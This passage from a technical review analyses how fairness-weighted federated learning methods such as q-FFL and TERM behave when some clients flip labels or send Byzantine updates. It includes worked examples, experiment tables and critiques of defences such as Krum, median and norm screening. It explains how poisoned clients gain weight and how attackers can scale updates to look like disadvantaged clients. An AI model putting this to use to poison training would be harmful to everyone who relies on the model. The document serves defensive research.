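The decline in the disadvantaged client's share depends on the poisoned clients having a larger loss. If their losses were also 1.2, its share would rise with $q$ towards one third, although the poisoned pair would get the other two thirds. If the disadvantaged client had the largest loss, a high enough $q$ would give it nearly all the weight. Fair weighting therefore fails this client most clearly when the model is good enough to give the wrong labels a very low probability but still gives the client's correct labels only a moderate one.

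### Worked example B: where training settles

Example A shows a single round, but the poisoned clients' extra weight then changes the model, which changes the losses again. A second illustrative calculation shows where this process ends.

There are two classes, and every client has the same inputs, so the model can't treat poisoned clients differently. A fifth of the clients have flipped every label. The model has one adjustable number $p$, the probability it gives to the true label. A regular client's loss is $-\ln p$, a poisoned client's is $-\ln(1-p)$, and q-FFL minimises (leaving out a constant factor)

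$$0.8\,(-\ln p)^{q+1}+0.2\,(-\ln(1-p))^{q+1}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.8\,(-\ln p)^q}{p}=\frac{0.2\,(-\ln(1-p))^q}{1-p}.$$

The numerators are the two groups' total weights. At the solution, their ratio is $p$ to $1-p$, so the probability the model gives to the wrong label equals the poisoned clients' share of the weight. With equal weights, that share is 20% and $p$ is 0.8. The table gives the solutions for other values of $q$ and for a network where only 1% of clients are poisoned.

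| Poisoned clients | $q=0$ | $q=1$ | $q=2$ | $q=5$ | Limit as $q$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

As $q$ tends to infinity, q-FFL minimises only the larger of the two losses, which is smallest when both are equal, at $p=0.5$. The result is the same for any number of poisoned clients above zero, so a single client with flipped labels is enough to make the model no better than a coin toss. Mao and colleagues likewise call the AFL objective vulnerable to poisoning if the server optimises it directly.

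TERM has an exact solution here, in which the odds of the true label are

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=4^{1/(t+1)}.$$

At $t=1$ the odds are 2 to 1, so $p$ is two thirds. At $t=-0.5$ the odds are 16 to 1, and $p$ rises to 0.94. A negative $t$ therefore protects the regular majority but harms any disadvantaged client.

The equilibrium also shows that high shares like those in example A fall as training continues. Suppose a model trained with equal weights has overshot to $p=0.9$, and the server then switches to $q=1$. The poisoned fifth of clients immediately gets 85% of the weight. The model moves towards the wrong labels, the poisoned clients' loss falls, and their share settles at 36%. The feedback therefore limits itself, but the resulting model is worse than the one plain averaging produces.

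In this example, the model's confidence falls before its accuracy does. As long as $p$ is above 0.5, the true class is still the most likely one, so a model that always predicts the most likely class makes no mistakes. In a real dataset, the model is less confident about some photographs than others, and the same drop in confidence can make it misclassify the uncertain ones, though this calculation doesn't show how many.

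### When only some of the labels are wrong

Both examples assume that a poisoned client has only wrong labels. A client with a mix of correct and wrong labels has an intermediate loss. In example A, suppose correctly labelled examples have a loss of 0.4 and wrongly labelled ones have a loss of 2.4. A client with a fraction $\rho$ of wrong labels then has a loss of $0.4+2\rho$. At $\rho=0.4$ this is 1.2, the same as the disadvantaged client's loss, so any method that uses only the current loss gives both clients the same weight.

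Relabelling only some of a client's examples usually does less damage, because the client's weight also multiplies the gradients of its correct labels. Loss weighting therefore rewards an attacker for concentrating wrong labels on few clients. Suppose the attacker can relabel as many examples as one client holds in the network of example A. Under plain averaging, the wrong labels get 10% of the total weight whether they are all on one client or split equally between two. At $q=1$, they get 35% if they are on one client and 21% if they are split.

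The fairness weight helps an attacker less when the attack targets a single class. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022) considers attackers who relabel one class as another, such as sevens as ones. If a client has equal numbers of all ten digits, this changes only a tenth of its labels. With the losses above, its loss rises from 0.4 to 0.6, and its weight at $q=1$ is only 1.5 times an ordinary client's. But in the paper's most heterogeneous setting, each client has only one class, so an attacker who has only sevens and relabels them changes all of its labels.

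### When the model learns the wrong labels

A large network can memorise individual examples, including those with wrong labels. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the labels at random. At first the network predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled photographs, but later it reproduced the wrong labels. Liu, Abedsoltan and Belkin likewise found that the loss on mislabelled examples reversed direction and fell towards zero.

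A poisoned client's loss weight depends on its loss, so the weight must fall at that stage too. The large weight is therefore temporary if the model has enough capacity and trains for long enough. But the loss falls only after the model has learned what the attacker wanted, so a low loss on a poisoned client can mean that the attack has already succeeded.

Networks can memorise wrong labels even without fair weighting. *Coherent Gradients* (2020) reports that once a network has fitted the correct examples, the corrupted ones account for most of the gradient's magnitude for most of the remaining training. Fair weighting would probably make this stage start earlier, since it gives wrong labels more weight before the model has fitted them. These studies can't confirm that, because they trained on pooled data with equal weights. They also used random errors, and a consistent false rule such as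 a pairwise flip may be easier to learn.

### Weight share and actual pull

The weight multiplies a gradient, so its effect on the model also depends on the gradient's length and direction. A weight share of 54.5% therefore does not mean that 54.5% of the model's movement is towards wrong answers.

The poisoned clients' share of the weight can understate their pull on the model. In example B at $p=0.9$, they have 20% of the weight under plain averaging, but their output error is nine times that of the regular clients, so they pull more than twice as hard, in the opposite direction. At $q=1$ they pull about 49 times as hard.

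A poisoned client's weight can also overstate the effect of the attack, because much of the client's update may be the same as an honest one. *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* compares two updates from one client on CIFAR-10, one with honest labels and one with its cats relabelled as dogs. The two updates differed in length by less than 0.01% and in direction by 0.41 degrees. The attack was visible only in the parameters connected to the outputs for "cat" and "dog", where the poisoned gradient was almost three times as long as the honest one (64.4 against 23.4) and pointed 115 degrees away from it. Extra weight for this client would mostly reinforce what it has in common with honest clients, but it would also strongly shift the boundary between cats and dogs.

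*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) reports a much sharper conflict, again on CIFAR-10. While the network was memorising the wrong labels, the cosine of the angle between the average gradients of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples was mostly below −0.75, where −1 means exactly opposite. The two findings are compatible because this comparison isolates the mislabelled examples, whereas the client in the other experiment had mislabelled only one class. A client with only wrong labels should be closer to the result in this paper, and it also has the largest loss weight.

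The length of the step depends on how the server uses the weights. With the correction that Li and colleagues built into q-FFL, the step is never longer than an ordinary gradient step using only the client with the largest gradient, however large a poisoned client's loss becomes.

A server that multiplies the average of the weighted gradients by a fixed step size has no such protection. In example A at $q=2$, the ten weights add up to 14.1 instead of 10, and one client with a loss of 10 would add 100 to that total. Sun and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the sum of the estimated loss weights, counting any weight below 1 as 1. They note that the division changes only the length of the step, not its direction.

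## What label-poisoning experiments show about fair methods

The worked examples above predict that loss weighting makes label poisoning worse, but experiments only partly confirm this. In a 2021 test, a fair method lost far more accuracy to wrong labels than plain averaging did, but in a September 2026 test, q-FFL was more robust than plain averaging.

### Ten clients, two of them poisoned

In the 2026 test, Zheng and colleagues divided the training pictures among ten clients with a Dirichlet partition. In its usual form, this method randomly draws each client's share of each class, and a smaller "concentration" makes the shares more unequal. They used a concentration of 0.5 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10. Two random pictures of the same class land on the same client 25% of the time at 0.5 and 55% at 0.1, compared with 10% in an even split. At 0.1, one or two clients often hold most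 of a class.

The experiments used a small fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In the attacks, two of the ten clients had randomly or pairwise flipped labels. The table gives results for the methods that do no screening. Each cell lists average accuracy (%), accuracy variance and worst-client accuracy (%), all for regular clients scored on correct labels.

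| Dataset and method | No attack | Random flips | Pairwise flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FedAvg | 71.5 / 40.9 / 54.6 | 60.6 / 177.7 / 37.6 | 60.0 / 203.4 / 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, q-FFL | 67.9 / 40.5 / 57.2 | 60.6 / 106.1 / 46.3 | 62.7 / 131.2 / 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10, AdaFed | 70.9 / 31.8 / 56.2 | 61.2 / 110.6 / 46.0 | 61.7 / 106.3 / 50.5 |
| CIFAR-10, FedMGDA+ | 70.3 / 37.9 / 54.4 | 55.9 / 104.2 / 45.2 | 63.1 / 118.5 / 49.0 |
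| Fashion-MNIST, FedAvg | 86.9 / 20.0 / 79.4 | 77.1 / 141.4 / 58.2 | 75.7 / 153.1 / 55.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, q-FFL | 88.4 / 16.1 / 81.3 | 81.7 / 73.7 / 66.0 | 82.6 / 48.4 / 66.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, AdaFed | 85.6 / 12.5 / 79.2 | 74.6 / 129.5 / 55.2 | 73.1 / 139.2 / 55.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, FedMGDA+ | 88.6 / 15.5 / 82.0 | 73.7 / 126.1 / 56.9 | 76.9 / 155.3 / 56.2 |

Poisoning clearly hurts q-FFL. On CIFAR-10, pairwise flips more than tripled its variance, from 40.5 to 131.2, and cut its worst client's accuracy from 57.2% to 38.4%. But the same flips raised FedAvg's variance from 40.9 to 203.4 and cut its worst client's accuracy from 54.6% to 33.0%. q-FFL had lower variance and a more accurate worst client than FedAvg in all four attacked settings. Its average accuracy was higher in three of them and nearly equal in the fourth. These tests therefore do not show that q-FFL ends up worse than equal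 weighting.

The methods that look for a common direction were less consistent. On CIFAR-10, AdaFed and FedMGDA+ both improved the worst client's accuracy, by 16 to 18 points under pairwise flips. On Fashion-MNIST, they were no better than FedAvg overall, and AdaFed had lower average and worst-client accuracy than FedAvg under both attacks.

Zheng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars, and the variance under attack covers only eight regular clients, so one client can dominate it. Under pairwise flips on CIFAR-10, FedAvg's worst client was 27 points below the average and accounted for about 45% of the variance. q-FFL's worst client accounted for 56%. A different random split, or a different choice of which two clients to poison, could change the comparison considerably.

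On Fashion-MNIST, increasing the number of poisoned clients from two to three raised q-FFL's variance under pairwise flips from 48.4 to 92.0 and lowered its worst client's accuracy from 66.3% to 56.2%.

### A larger network, and the opposite result

In *Ditto*, Li and colleagues compared plain averaging with TERM at $t=1$ in networks of 23 to 515 devices. They corrupted the labels on a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the devices, flipping the labels in two-class tasks and replacing them with uniformly random ones in other tasks. The table gives average accuracy on honest devices in per cent, with the standard deviation across devices in brackets. Each device holds one writer's handwritten letters and digits in FEMNIST, one celebrity's photographs in CelebA, and one vehicle's sensor readings in Vehicle.

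| Dataset and method | Clean | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 80% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain mean | 91.1 (8) | 89.7 (8) | 85.5 (10) | 75.3 (13) |
| Fashion-MNIST, TERM | 90.9 (7) | 75.1 (12) | 63.7 (13) | 54.7 (11) |
| FEMNIST, plain mean | 80.4 (11) | 77.3 (11) | 72.7 (12) | 57.4 (15) |
| FEMNIST, TERM | 80.9 (11) | 63.6 (15) | 56.2 (13) | 47.8 (12) |
| CelebA, plain mean | 91.1 (19) | 81.0 (22) | 53.5 (26) | 22.8 (21) |
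| CelebA, TERM | 90.5 (17) | 72.4 (27) | 50.9 (27) | 19.5 (21) |
| Vehicle, plain mean | 86.6 (16) | 84.7 (8) | 64.3 (10) | 26.0 (27) |
| Vehicle, TERM | 87.0 (8) | 72.1 (6) | 57.2 (8) | 40.4 (13) |

Without an attack, the two methods were almost equally accurate. With a fifth of the devices poisoned, TERM was 9 to 15 points less accurate than plain averaging on these four datasets, and its accuracy was also less uniform on three of them. The experiments also included two more datasets, StackOverflow (predicting the tags of posts) and a version of FEMNIST in which each device has only five classes. Across all six datasets and three levels of poisoning, TERM was less accurate than plain averaging in 16 of 18 comparisons. The exceptions were Vehicle at 80% and StackOverflow at 20%, where the difference was 0.2 points.

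They also raised $t$ from 1 to 2 and 5 under the same attack, and accuracy fell as $t$ rose. They take this as a sign that the fair method overfits to the corrupted devices. The weight formulas predict this pattern, though step size may also have contributed. They report one learning rate per dataset and chose the number of rounds by running plain averaging on clean data, so the training schedule may have suited plain averaging better than TERM.

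The same experiments include defences that are not designed for fairness. Krum keeps only the update that lies closest to its neighbours, and multi-Krum averages several of the closest. Clipping shortens long updates, "k-norm" discards the longest ones, and the coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter. For Krum, multi-Krum and k-norm, the server was given the expected number of malicious devices, which a real server would not have.

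With a fifth of the devices poisoned, multi-Krum, clipping and k-norm beat plain averaging by about one point of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and by one to two points on FEMNIST. The median and Krum did worse than plain averaging on both datasets. On FEMNIST, the median reached 62.7% and Krum 5.9%, compared with 77.3% for plain averaging. On the version with five classes per device, the median reached only 7.9% with no devices poisoned, while plain averaging reached 72.0%.

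Li and colleagues also tried a defence that uses only the update with the $(k+1)$-th largest loss, where $k$ is the expected number of malicious devices. On CelebA with a fifth of the devices poisoned, its accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 81.0% for the plain mean. Part of this gap probably comes from using a single update per round.

Their summary is that robust methods either gain accuracy and lose fairness or fail to be robust at all. The evidence for a loss of fairness is weaker than this summary suggests. At 20% poisoning, multi-Krum's standard deviation equals the plain mean's on Fashion-MNIST, FEMNIST and CelebA. The clear case of lost fairness is Vehicle, where multi-Krum raised accuracy from 84.7% to 86.7% but also raised the standard deviation from 8 points to 18.

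### When low variance is bad news

Krum's result on FEMNIST has a standard deviation of 5 points, less than half of plain averaging's 11. By variance alone, the model that is wrong 94% of the time is the fairer one. A low average forces a low variance: if the average accuracy is $\bar a$, written as a fraction, the variance is at most

$$\bar a\,(1-\bar a),$$

which shrinks to zero as $\bar a$ does.

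Variance can therefore rise and then fall as an attack gets stronger. With plain averaging on CelebA, the standard deviation rises from 19 points to 22 and then 26 as poisoning reaches half of the devices, but drops to 21 at 80%, when average accuracy is only 22.8%. At 80% poisoning on Fashion-MNIST, TERM also looks fairer than plain averaging, with a standard deviation of 11 points against 13, but its accuracy is 20 points lower.

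The problem can arise without an attack. In *FOCUS*, Chu, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran q-FFL on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of which had upside-down pictures. They measured unfairness as the largest gap between any two clients' excess losses, where a client's excess loss is its loss minus an estimate of the lowest loss achievable on its data. Raising $q$ from 1 to 10 narrowed the gap from 0.473 to 0.379, but accuracy fell from 59.2% to 12.1%, close to random guessing among ten classes. At $q=10$, the average loss and the worst client's loss were both 2.526, higher than the 2.303 that results from giving every class the same probability.

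Less extreme cases are harder to spot. In Zheng and colleagues' test with random label flips on Fashion-MNIST, AdaFed had lower variance than FedAvg (129.5 against 141.4), but also lower average and worst-client accuracy. Poisoning can even reduce the variation in accuracy between clients without lowering accuracy much. On Vehicle, corrupting a fifth of the devices halved the standard deviation under plain averaging, from 16 points to 8, and lowered accuracy by about two points. Vehicle has only 23 devices, so this result may depend on which ones were corrupted.

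q-FFL's lead over FedAvg in the 2026 test is not of this kind, because its worst client also did better in every attacked setting and its average was at least as high.

### Why q-FFL may have held up

The explanations below are hypotheses, since Zheng and colleagues report accuracies but not the weights that clients received during training.

The attack may also have raised regular clients' losses, and so their weights. In a ten-client network with a very uneven data split, a poisoned client can hold most of a class, such as cats. If it labels them as frogs, a model trained with equal weights learns to classify cats as frogs, and a regular client with a few correctly labelled cats then has the large loss. Loss weighting favours clients whose labels disagree with the current model's predictions, so it gives this regular client more weight. In a simplified case where the wrong labels carry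 80% of the weight on cats and nothing else affects the losses, the calculation is worked example B with the roles reversed. The probability of the true label rises from 0.20 with equal weights to 0.36 at $q=1$ and 0.41 at $q=2$. It stays below one half, but the model might now classify some of the clearer cats correctly.

This could also explain why the 2021 results went the other way. In the Fashion-MNIST network of *Ditto*, each of 500 devices had five of the ten classes, so about 250 devices held any given class. When a random fifth of the devices are poisoned, a large majority of those holding each class still have the correct label, so giving high-loss devices extra weight mostly helps the wrong labels. FEMNIST provides a rough check, because in its version with five classes per device, only about eight of the 100 devices hold each class, and a few poisoned ones can outweigh the rest.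 TERM's deficit at 20% poisoning was 1.3 points in that version, compared with 13.7 in the version divided by writer.

Other results fit less well. When 80% of devices have flipped labels in a two-class task, the correct labels are in the minority, so TERM should help. It did on Vehicle (40.4% against 26.0%) but not on CelebA (19.5% against 22.8%). q-FFL's advantage in average accuracy was larger on Fashion-MNIST than on CIFAR-10, although Fashion-MNIST had the milder split.

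The model may also have partly learned the pairwise flips, which would have reduced the poisoned clients' extra weight. With random flips, the best a model can do without memorising individual pictures is to spread its probability over the nine wrong classes, which leaves a loss of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. On both datasets, FedAvg's average accuracy was lower under pairwise flips than under random flips, and q-FFL's was higher, which fits this idea. But the differences are at most about two points, and q-FFL's worst client on CIFAR-10 did much worse under pairwise flips (38.4%) than under random flips (46.3%).

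Learning a consistent mislabelling rule is still harmful in itself. Tsai, Yen and Chen (2026), in *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning*, compared three kinds of mislabelling under plain averaging. The most damaging kind relabelled each of several consecutive classes as the next class, and random errors did less harm.

A third possibility is that the settings favoured q-FFL. Zheng and colleagues do not state $q$ or the step size in the paper. At $q=0.1$, a client with ten times the loss gets only 1.26 times the weight, so a small $q$ would make q-FFL behave almost like plain averaging. The step-size correction built into q-FFL can also slow training, and a slower run may end before the model has learned many of the wrong labels. On clean Fashion-MNIST, q-FFL had higher average accuracy than FedAvg, 88.4% to 86.9%, even though FedAvg targets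 the average loss, so something other than protection from poisoning probably contributed to q-FFL's lead. Any advantage need not have been deliberate, since q-FFL was a rival to the capped weights that Zheng and colleagues propose, which had the lowest variance in all four attacked settings.

The loss weight can still do harm. *Ditto* provides some evidence of this, and *Federated Learning Meets Multi-objective Optimization* (2020), which introduced FedMGDA+, provides more direct evidence. In its experiment on the Adult census data, a client added a constant to the loss it reported. A constant does not change the gradient, so the attack worked only through the weight. AFL and q-FFL did slightly better than FedMGDA+ without the attack, but their performance was close to the worst case under it. FedMGDA+ was unaffected by a constant of any size. A client with wrong labels cannot choose its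 loss this freely, but the experiment shows that a large enough weight does damage by itself.

### Settings and models not yet tested

These experiments rarely vary the strength of fairness and the amount of poisoning together. *Ditto* does so for TERM at three values of $t$. Chu and colleagues vary $q$ without wrong labels, and Zheng and colleagues vary the poisoned fraction without reporting different values of $q$. In October 2026 Sun and colleagues varied $q$ under attack, but only for their own screened method. Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan (2025), in *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, confirm that a negative $t$ suppresses corrupted outliers and that a positive $t$ increases the number of rare-class members found. Their examples arrive one at a time, and there are no clients. They also test the two effects on separate tasks, so they don't show how the method would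 divide weight between a rare class and corrupted data.

The models in these experiments are small. The poisoned-label tests in *Ditto* use linear models and convolutional networks, and those of Zheng and colleagues use the two small networks described above. Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, and a small recurrent network that sorts news articles by topic. On the news task, with $q=1$ and four attackers joining ten honest clients in each round, random noise cut q-FFL's accuracy from 81.5% to 27.1%. These attackers send arbitrary messages instead of flipping labels, and the comparison has no equally weighted baseline, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from the fairness weights.

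The largest language model in these studies is BERT-base, which Chu and colleagues trained to classify restaurant and film reviews. Raising $q$ from 0.1 to 10 lowered accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.9%, a much smaller fall than on the rotated pictures, but every label was correct. None of the studies tests fair weighting on a large generative language model with poisoned clients. This is a guess, but because a pre-trained model starts with smaller losses on correct labels, wrong labels could stand out sooner and give poisoned clients more weight earlier in training.

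### A test that would decide

The disagreement between the 2021 and 2026 results is cheap to investigate, because the networks are small and both groups have published their code. A suitable experiment would have these parts:

1. Train with $q$ at 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and with zero to three of ten clients poisoned, using both kinds of flip and both an even and a very uneven split.
2. Divide the loss weights by their sum before each step, so that a larger $q$ cannot lengthen the step just by inflating the weights, and use the same set of step sizes for every $q$.
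3. Repeat each setting with different random splits and different poisoned clients.
4. Record every client's loss and weight share in each round, along with average accuracy, variance and worst-client accuracy on the regular clients.

Two extra runs would make the results easier to interpret. The first would give the poisoned clients the same share of the total weight as under equal weighting and divide the rest among the regular clients by loss. The difference between this run and ordinary q-FFL would measure the harm done by amplifying the poisoned clients. The second would leave the poisoned clients out. In an uneven split, they may hold most of the correct examples of a class before the attack, so some of the lost accuracy may come from losing those examples rather than from the wrong labels.

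The recorded shares would distinguish between the hypotheses. If q-FFL's advantage comes from regular clients that hold a mostly poisoned class, their shares should rise well above 10%, and the advantage should disappear in an even split. If the model learns the pairwise flips, the poisoned pair's share should rise and then fall, perhaps below 20%, but stay high under random flips. If the 2026 settings were simply mild, the poisoned share should stay near 20% at small $q$, and q-FFL should fall behind plain averaging as $q$ grows.

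## Why removing suspicious updates removes disadvantaged clients

A server can defend against poisoned clients by discarding suspicious updates before it averages the rest. It has no access to the clients' labels, so it has to judge each client by its update. The usual defences flag an update that is far from the others or has an unusually large norm, but an honest client with unusual data can send such an update too.

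### Four defences and what they assume

Suppose the server receives $n$ updates, each with one number per parameter, and wants to withstand up to $\hat f$ attackers.

Krum uses the update of a single client. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, define a version with three steps:

1. For each update, the server finds the $n-\hat f$ closest updates, counting the update itself.
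2. It adds up the distances to them.
3. It applies the update with the smallest total and ignores all the others.

With the coordinate-wise median, the server sorts the $n$ values it received for each parameter and uses the middle one. The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter, but the server drops the $\hat f$ largest and $\hat f$ smallest values and averages the remaining $n-2\hat f$. With norm-based screening, the server discards whole updates. It removes a fixed fraction $\beta$ of them, starting with those of greatest length, or norm, and averages the rest.

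These rules lose little if all regular clients have similar data. Any regular update is then close to the average, extreme values are mostly noise or attacks, and regular updates have similar lengths. Zhou and colleagues point out that the usual proofs for Krum, the median and the trimmed mean assume that every client's data come from the same distribution.

When clients hold different kinds of data, the same rules can push the model the wrong way. Suppose ten clients each hold pictures of a different class, and the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.05 on every picture, although a tenth of the pictures are cats. One parameter raises or lowers the score for "cat" on all pictures. By the output-error formula given earlier, its gradient is 0.05 on the nine clients without cats and −0.95 on the client with cats. The plain mean is −0.05, so gradient descent raises the score, as it should.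 The median is 0.05. The trimmed mean is also 0.05 if the server drops one value from each end, because −0.95 is one of the two values dropped. Both rules therefore lower a score that was already too low. Krum would apply one client's update in full, which raises the score of that client's class and lowers the scores of the other nine.

This may be why the median reached only 7.9% in the *Ditto* experiments on the handwriting data with five classes per device, even though nobody was attacking.

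### Fair weighting lengthens the updates that norm screening discards

Under q-FFL, a client sends $f_i^{\,q}\nabla f_i$, whose norm is the loss weight times the norm of the gradient. Norm screening ranks clients by this product, so giving a badly served client more weight also makes it rank as more suspicious.

Worked example A shows the effect. Seven regular clients each have a loss of 0.4, one disadvantaged client has a loss of 1.2, and two poisoned clients each have a loss of 2.4. For simplicity, suppose that all ten gradients have length 1 before weighting. At $q=1$, each weighted gradient's length then equals its client's loss.

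| Clients in the round | Updates discarded | Who is discarded | Disadvantaged client's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned | 0 | Nobody | 13.6% |
| Two poisoned | 2 | Both poisoned clients | 30% |
| Two poisoned | 3 | Both poisoned clients and the disadvantaged client | 0% |
| None poisoned | 0 | Nobody | 25% |
| None poisoned | 2 | The disadvantaged client and one ordinary client | 0% |

Norm screening helps the disadvantaged client in the second row, where the poisoned clients have the longest updates and the server discards exactly as many updates as there are attackers. If the server discards one more, or if nobody is attacking, the disadvantaged client's update is discarded and the client goes from having extra influence to having none. The same happens if the poisoned clients have only some wrong labels and therefore smaller losses than the disadvantaged client.

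Sun and colleagues give an identity that explains why a better threshold cannot fix this. Let $F$ be a client's loss and $D$ its update before weighting. For any positive number $c$,

$$(cF)^q\,(c^{-q}D)=F^qD.$$

At $q=1$, a client with a loss of 2 and an update $D$ sends $2D$. A malicious client with a loss of 0.5 that has scaled its update up to $4D$ also sends $2D$. The server receives the same vector in both cases, so it cannot use the vector's length to distinguish a disadvantaged client from an attacker.

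Asking clients to report their losses separately would not solve the problem, because a Byzantine client could report a false loss and a poisoned client would truthfully report a large one. However, the identity concerns only the length of an update, and its direction may still contain useful information.

### H-nobs: a fair objective with norm screening

H-nobs, the method of Zhou and colleagues, combines the two ideas directly. It accepts any fair objective that each client can compute from its own data, including q-FFL. Each round has four steps:

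1. The server sends the current model to all $m$ clients.
2. Each honest client computes the gradient $g_i$ of its own fair objective.
3. Honest clients send their gradients, and Byzantine clients send whatever they like.
4. The server discards the longest fraction $\beta$ of the gradients, averages the rest and takes a step against the result.

The fraction $\beta$ must be at least as large as the fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine clients. Lemma 1 of the paper limits how far the server's result $G$ can be from $\nabla H$, the average gradient that all clients would have sent if they were honest:

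$$\lVert G-\nabla H\rVert\le\frac{2\alpha}{1-\beta}\lVert\nabla H\rVert+\max_{i\ \text{honest}}\lVert g_i-\nabla H\rVert.$$

The proof bounds how far each gradient the server keeps can be from $\nabla H$. An honest gradient that the server keeps is at most $\Delta$ away, where $\Delta$ is the last term above. A Byzantine gradient that it keeps cannot be longer than the longest honest one, because the server discards at least as many gradients as there are attackers. The longest honest gradient has length at most $\Delta+\lVert\nabla H\rVert$, so the Byzantine gradient is at most $\Delta+2\lVert\nabla H\rVert$ away from $\nabla H$. Byzantine gradients make up at most a fraction $\alpha/(1-\beta)$ of the gradients kept, and averaging over those gradients gives the bound.

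The paper uses an example with three clients to show that the bound cannot be tightened in general. Their honest gradients would be 4, 5 and 6, but the second client is Byzantine and sends −5.98. The server discards the single longest gradient, which is the honest 6. The average of the other two is −0.99, while the correct value is 5. The error is therefore 5.99, just under the bound of 6.

The lemma holds when up to half of the clients are Byzantine, but the convergence theorems need fewer than a third. The attackers' contribution has to be smaller than the true gradient, because otherwise it could cancel the gradient and stop progress. This requires $2\alpha/(1-\beta)<1$, and since $\beta\ge\alpha$, the condition can hold only if $\alpha<1/3$. For strongly convex objectives the limit can be much lower, because it also depends on how unevenly the objective curves.

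Even below that limit, training stops improving at some distance from the goal. Let $\sigma$ bound the distance between any client's fair gradient and the average, and write $C=2\alpha/(1-\beta)$. With the best choice of a free constant in the theorem for nonconvex losses, the part of the bound on the squared gradient that more rounds cannot remove is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{(1-C)^2}.$$

With 20% attackers and 20% screening, this is $4\sigma^2$. With no attackers, it is still $\sigma^2$. Fair weighting will usually increase $\sigma$ because it scales up the gradients of clients with large losses.

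The guarantee that Zhou and colleagues describe as certified fairness and robustness does not protect a disadvantaged client. Suppose there is no attack and the server discards the same client in every round. The average of the remaining $m-1$ gradients is then at most $\sigma/(m-1)$ away from $\nabla H$, well within the bound. A server could therefore satisfy the lemma without ever learning from that client.

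### What screening costs when nobody is attacking

Zhou and colleagues tested H-nobs on Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails marked as spam or legitimate. They trained a logistic regression model on 20 nodes with 153 emails each. Eight nodes had only spam, and the other twelve had only legitimate mail. The table shows accuracy when all nodes are honest, with the variance across nodes in brackets.

| Fairness setting | No screening | 10% discarded | 20% discarded | 30% discarded |
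|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q=0$ | 92.5% (480) | 92.7% (389) | 92.5% (396) | 92.2% (392) |
| $q=0.5$ | 92.0% (405) | 92.4% (364) | 92.3% (368) | 92.2% (381) |
| $q=1$ | 91.3% (269) | 92.0% (327) | 91.9% (331) | 91.1% (349) |
| $q=2$ | 86.9% (156) | 89.5% (253) | 89.0% (243) | 88.9% (260) |

Without fair weighting, discarding 20% of the gradients lowers the variance from 480 to 396. Zhou and colleagues explain this as a coincidence in which the screening suppressed some nodes that were pulling the model in conflicting directions. Discarding gradients also lowers the variance at $q=0.5$, from 405 to 368, but raises it when fair weighting is stronger, from 269 to 331 at $q=1$ and from 156 to 243 at $q=2$.

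Screening therefore cancels much of what fair weighting achieves. Raising $q$ from 0 to 1 cuts the variance by 44% without screening but by only 16% when the server discards a fifth of the gradients. At $q=2$ the cuts are 68% and 39%. Screening at $q=2$ also recovers about two points of accuracy, so its effect resembles that of lowering $q$.

The appendix repeats the test on two more datasets, with clients divided by sex instead of by label. On law school records at $q=1$, discarding 20% raised the variance from 353 to 451, while accuracy rose from 87.3% to 90.2%. On credit card records, the variance rose from 987 to 1,058. The variance rose on all three datasets, but the size of the increase varied a lot.

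### Screening under attack

In the attacked version of the Spambase test, four of the 20 nodes were Byzantine, two from each group, and $q$ was 1. In the table, "reversed average" means attackers send the honest average multiplied by −0.5 or −50. "Small shift" is the ALIE attack, which moves the average by small amounts that look like ordinary variation. The paper gives no variance when accuracy is below 65%.

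| Attack | q-FFL, no screening | With norm screening | With trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% (269) | 91.9% (331) | 91.5% (316) |
| Sign flipping | 61.1% | 91.0% (265) | 87.4% (143) |
| Label flipping | 80.1% (150) | 81.5% (220) | 87.9% (61) |
| Reversed average, × 0.5 | 89.8% (76) | 87.1% (437) | 90.8% (357) |
| Reversed average, × 50 | 61.1% | 90.3% (94) | 71.1% (186) |
| Small shift | 76.0% (211) | 90.0% (72) | 88.1% (62) |

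Norm screening has the highest worst-case accuracy, 81.5% compared with 71.1% for the trimmed mean, and is very effective against long updates. But label flipping is the most important attack here, and norm screening gains only 1.4 points of accuracy against it and increases the variance. The trimmed mean gains almost eight points against label flipping and cuts the variance by more than half.

Judging updates by length works poorly when attackers send the average update reversed and at half length. Their vectors are short, so the four updates that norm screening rejects in each round probably come from honest nodes. Norm screening made the model less accurate than no screening did and raised the variance from 76 to 437.

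The median and Krum failed even without an attack, scoring 62.0% and 62.8%. A model that labels every email legitimate would score about 60%. Twelve of the 20 nodes hold only legitimate mail, and both rules can end up following that majority.

Basharat, Bian and colleagues (*Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning*, 2025) tried to catch attacks that use short updates by discarding the shortest updates as well as the longest. They also added random noise to each client's gradient to protect its privacy. On Spambase, with random noise as the attack and $q=1$, they report 92.0% accuracy with a variance of 116, compared with 89.1% and 350 for one-sided screening. Discarding short updates could plausibly help fairness, since under q-FFL the clients with the shortest updates are often the best served. But the method still discards the longest updates, including those of disadvantaged clients.

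The comparison may be unreliable. At $q=0$ and $q=0.5$, the paper's accuracies and variances for one-sided screening under attack are identical to those Zhou and colleagues reported without an attack. Zhou and colleagues also divided the emails differently and apparently added no privacy noise. The paper's convergence bound for nonconvex losses also has no term for attackers or for differences between clients, although the lemma before it has both.

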